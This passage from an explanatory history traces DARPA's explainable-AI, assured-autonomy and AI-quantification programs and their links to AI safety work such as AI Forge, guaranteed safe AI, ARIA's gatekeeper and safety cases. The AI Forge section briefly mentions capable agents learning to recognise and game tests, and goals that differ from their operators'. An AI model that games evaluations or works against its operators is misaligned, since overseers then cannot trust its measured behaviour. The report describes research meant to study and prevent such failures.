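4. Repeat until the symbolic part stops changing.

Suppose a drone takes ten pictures a second of a car traveling at 15 meters per second. An equation for the car's motion implies that it moves 1.5 meters between pictures. If the network's next estimate places the car 40 meters from its last position, the system can reject that estimate, whereas a network that treats every picture separately would have no basis for rejecting it.

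DARPA cited a 2020 study as grounds for confidence. In that study, a system learned policies as small programs that people could read and verify, and it avoided crashes even in an unfamiliar environment. In another study, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects were positioned in a scene, with accuracy 30–40% above the baseline in several cases. Each result came from a specific application.

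ANSR's test was much harder than those in Assured Autonomy, where vehicles only had to follow a path, avoid obstacles or inspect the seafloor. After a soldier had chosen the area, an ANSR drone had to survey a crowded city by itself and tell adversaries from noncombatants. It would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, and a person would supervise the payload's use.

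DARPA also planned a stricter evaluation than Collins's taxiing demonstration, in which the engineers had chosen the defect themselves. One team would attack the others' assurance claims, for example by changing how people and vehicles moved in a scene, and performance was supposed to fall by less than 5%. Developers also had to identify situations where they could not give assurance and estimate the risk in them.

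Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) gives ANSR's budget as $9.62 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. That adds up to about $47 million. Forecast International attributes the 2026 drop to a reorganization of DARPA's budget and, probably, to the program nearing its end. The call planned 48 months of work from January 2023, so if DARPA kept to the schedule, ANSR would be in its last months of live demonstrations in late 2026.

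*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes a later DARPA program, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), which combines learning with logic. CLARA defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs, which brings together the aims of XAI and Assured Autonomy. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a bidder asked whether the proofs were enough to show explainability, or whether teams should plan for the ethics reviews that experiments with people require. DARPA did not expect anyone except the independent evaluators to need such reviews. XAI's user studies suggest that this is risky, since people can find a correct explanation hard to use.

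### From explaining models to predicting them

By this time, DARPA had made trustworthiness a focus of its wider AI research. Its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy systems that followed a campaign of more than $2 billion in AI research since 2018.

In May 2024, DARPA (2024) announced AI Quantified (AIQ), with Shafto as its program manager. A chatbot may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it, so a high test score doesn't guarantee good performance in use. DARPA's *AIQ* states the program's hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee what an AI system can do and when.

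Some AIQ teams develop theories that predict the performance of transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Kitware, a software company formerly on Berkeley's XAI team as a partner, tests the predictions. Suppose a theory guarantees that a model will answer at least 90% of a certain kind of question correctly, but the model gets only 84% of a large new set right. The theory is wrong, even if its mathematics is correct, because one of its assumptions doesn't hold. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) puts the company's contract at $3.7 million and cites the company's experience in DARPA programs on explainable AI.

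XAI and AIQ share a leading researcher and a contractor, but AIQ uses a different approach. Gunning thought users would want to know, among other things, when a system tends to be right and when it tends to be wrong. XAI tried to teach users this through explanations, while AIQ tries to calculate it.

Shafto also connects DARPA with people who worry about much more advanced AI. He joined the agency from Rutgers in September 2023, according to DARPA's page on him, *Patrick Shafto*. In his profile on the Future of Life Institute's AI safety website, also titled *Patrick Shafto*, he wrote that understanding the long-run outcomes of human and AI behavior "directly addresses AI existential safety". The profile doesn't show that the institute paid for any of his research.

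In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto said he would review AIQ's first year. He described "promising avenues" toward guarantees, but wrote that there was essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how a model would perform in deployment.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control and resistance to attack. DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced such a program in June 2026 in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). The program's research agenda, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the relevant line of the plan.

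Its connection to XAI and Assured Autonomy is less clear. DARPA based the agenda on the plan, conversations with the people who wrote it, and a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 government agencies. It does not list either older program as a source. Matthew Marge, the program manager, was not an investigator on any of the XAI teams that Gunning and Aha list.

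Several of the goals are similar, however. DARPA wants explanations suited to particular users, and warns that automated tools could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much. It wants ways to correct an AI agent while it is running, which resembles the job of Assured Autonomy's monitors. It also wants tests of the agent to provide evidence for "a broader assurance case".

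The agenda also covers problems missing from the earlier programs' plans. It lists goal misspecification, in which a reward fails to capture what people want, as a cause of failure. It calls for better methods of scalable oversight and for secure sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an AI agent can do even if its goals differ from its operator's. It also warns that capable agents may learn to recognize a test and "game" it, whereas Boeing's taxiing network couldn't deliberately behave better in a simulator than on a runway.

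AI Forge is meant to give university researchers access to the computing power and models of leading companies. *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, says participants should expect to share the projects' intellectual property with each other, preferably through open-source licenses. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems.

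The program was still at an early stage in late 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge* later listed the first funding cycle as closed, which doesn't show that any projects had begun. For the second cycle, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine research challenges, down from 15, and a new research area called AI Assurance. One challenge in that area is to maintain "defensible mission assurance over time". This resembles the "continual assurance" Neema asked for in 2017, but the similar wording isn't evidence that one came from the other.

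### Describing units in language models

Network Dissection could label a unit only with concepts that people had already marked in its picture collection. In 2022, a group that included David Bau, the first author of Network Dissection, published a method called MILAN that writes its own descriptions. It takes the parts of images that most activate a unit, E, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

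log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

The first term favors descriptions that fit the images. The second penalizes common descriptions that would fit almost anything, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose "an object" has a probability of 0.3 given the images and 0.2 in general, while "a dog's ear" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. With λ set to 1 and natural logarithms, "an object" scores 0.4 and "a dog's ear" scores 4.6, so the method chooses the more specific description.

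OpenAI researchers applied a similar idea to language models in 2023. They showed GPT-4 passages of text marked with the activity of one unit in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and asked it to explain what the unit responded to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the unit's activity on other passages, and the researchers scored the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activity. They did this for 307,200 units. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

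Bau worked on both Network Dissection and MILAN, so the link from one to the other is clear. OpenAI's work shares no authors with Network Dissection, so the similarity between them is weaker evidence of influence. XAI's part is smaller still, because it probably funded extensions of Network Dissection rather than the original method.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, a group of researchers proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system meets the specification in that world. In the formula φ ⇒ ψ, the world model supplies φ, the specification is ψ, and the verifier is meant to show that φ implies ψ.

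The proposal's authors included Sanjit Seshia, one of the Berkeley researchers behind VerifAI and the TaxiNet study, as well as Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had co-written the 2016 article on research priorities. Researchers from DARPA's program and the AI safety community therefore worked on it together. Their collaboration doesn't show that Assured Autonomy inspired the proposal, because Russell and Tegmark had called for more work on verification before the program existed.

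The proposal's lead author, David Dalrymple, also started the Safeguarded AI program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that uses scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to check what other AI systems do. In the news story *British DARPA to build AI gatekeepers for quantitative safety guarantees*, Dalrymple compares the project to DARPA's HACMS program, not to Assured Autonomy. HACMS used formal verification to protect a small drone's software from hackers.

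Assured Autonomy is also connected to HACMS through Darren Cofer of Collins, who worked on both. HACMS is a better-documented influence on Safeguarded AI than Assured Autonomy is, but it is an imperfect guide to either program because HACMS researchers proved properties of conventional software, not of neural networks.

All three parts of the proposal are hard to build for a system that acts in the wider world. Vanderbilt's cruise-control proof failed when the researchers added friction to a model of two cars. A model of a hospital or an economy could be wrong in far more ways. Supporters can reply that a cautious model could allow for many possible worlds, but a system that must be safe in all of them may be unable to do much.

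### When government and philanthropic money met

The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is the clearest case of government and philanthropy jointly funding this kind of research. The NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The NSF planned to award $20 million over two years, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the program as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI.

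The NSF managed the reviews and decided the awards, while the donors could observe the process and see reviews without the reviewers' names. The donors' employees could not take part in proposals. Researchers had to credit both the NSF and the donors in their papers, so the mix of funding is easier to trace than it is for XAI and Assured Autonomy.

The NSF's call has a lot in common with Neema's, as well as some important differences.

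| Subject | Assured Autonomy | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Vehicles and other machines with "learning-enabled components" | "Learning-enabled systems" in any field, including medicine, finance and criminal justice |
| Evidence before use | Proofs and simulations | Proofs or rigorous tests; a proof for all inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible" |
| Evidence during use | Monitors that update an assurance case | Monitors for unexpected hazards and behavior |
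| Attackers | Included | Excluded |
| Wrong objectives | Not mentioned | Systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" count as unsafe |

The row on wrong objectives matters most because it covers a problem that Amodei and colleagues had emphasized and DARPA had left out. Open Philanthropy's involvement may explain why the NSF included it, but the NSF doesn't attribute parts of the call to particular partners. The NSF also doesn't mention DARPA in its description of the program, so the shared term "learning-enabled" doesn't prove that DARPA influenced it.

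NSF later announced 11 projects worth a total of $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. Projects could last three or four years, depending on their size, so a typical one received perhaps $250,000 to $330,000 a year. That is well below the $800,000 or more that Gunning had planned for each XAI team. The University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, which had both worked on Assured Autonomy, each took part in two projects. They shared one of these, which connected safety checks before deployment with monitoring afterwards.

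Another project, at the University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina, was to develop "Data-enabled Simplex", which would let a system adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. Collins also used a Simplex architecture for taxiing aircraft, but the shared name doesn't show that this project built on Collins's work, because engineers had developed the original Simplex architecture in the 1990s.

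Most of the projects were about reliability, such as stress tests for autonomous vehicles and safe control of power systems. Harvard's project was closer to the donors' usual concerns, since it covered the near-term and long-term safety of generative AI. The NSF has since archived the call, so researchers can no longer apply.

### Safety cases for frontier models

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases for frontier models, the most capable AI models. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that something is safe. The idea more likely came from older European safety engineering practice than from Assured Autonomy.

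In 2024, researchers at the UK government's AI Safety Institute published a template for arguing that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with hacking. The template divides this claim into narrower ones about particular kinds of attack, and uses test results as evidence that the model can't do the necessary tasks. The researchers wrote it in a notation of claims, arguments and evidence that safety engineers already used.

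The idea of updating a safety case during operation has a closer connection to Assured Autonomy, but it also predates the program. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, who helped calculate the taxiing aircraft's confidence in its position, had proposed "dynamic safety cases" with another researcher in 2015. The program paid to develop and test the idea on vehicles. Researchers later proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier models, but the shared name doesn't show whether they drew on the vehicle tests.

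### What happened to the software

Vanderbilt's NNV is the Assured Autonomy tool with the best evidence of ongoing maintenance. Its developers described a third version in 2026 and entered it in that year's verification competition. In 2023, after the program's planned end, Berkeley's researchers released a third major version of Scenic, their language for describing test scenes.

DARPA still links to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal from its page for Neema's program. The link helps engineers find the tools, but it doesn't show that anyone is fixing their bugs or adapting them to newer software.

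Kitware collected software from XAI's teams in the Explainable AI Toolkit. It kept developing one part, a package for making saliency maps, and was still releasing new versions in 2024. The package includes RISE, so engineers can use the method without the original paper's code. Tools from the other teams may no longer work.
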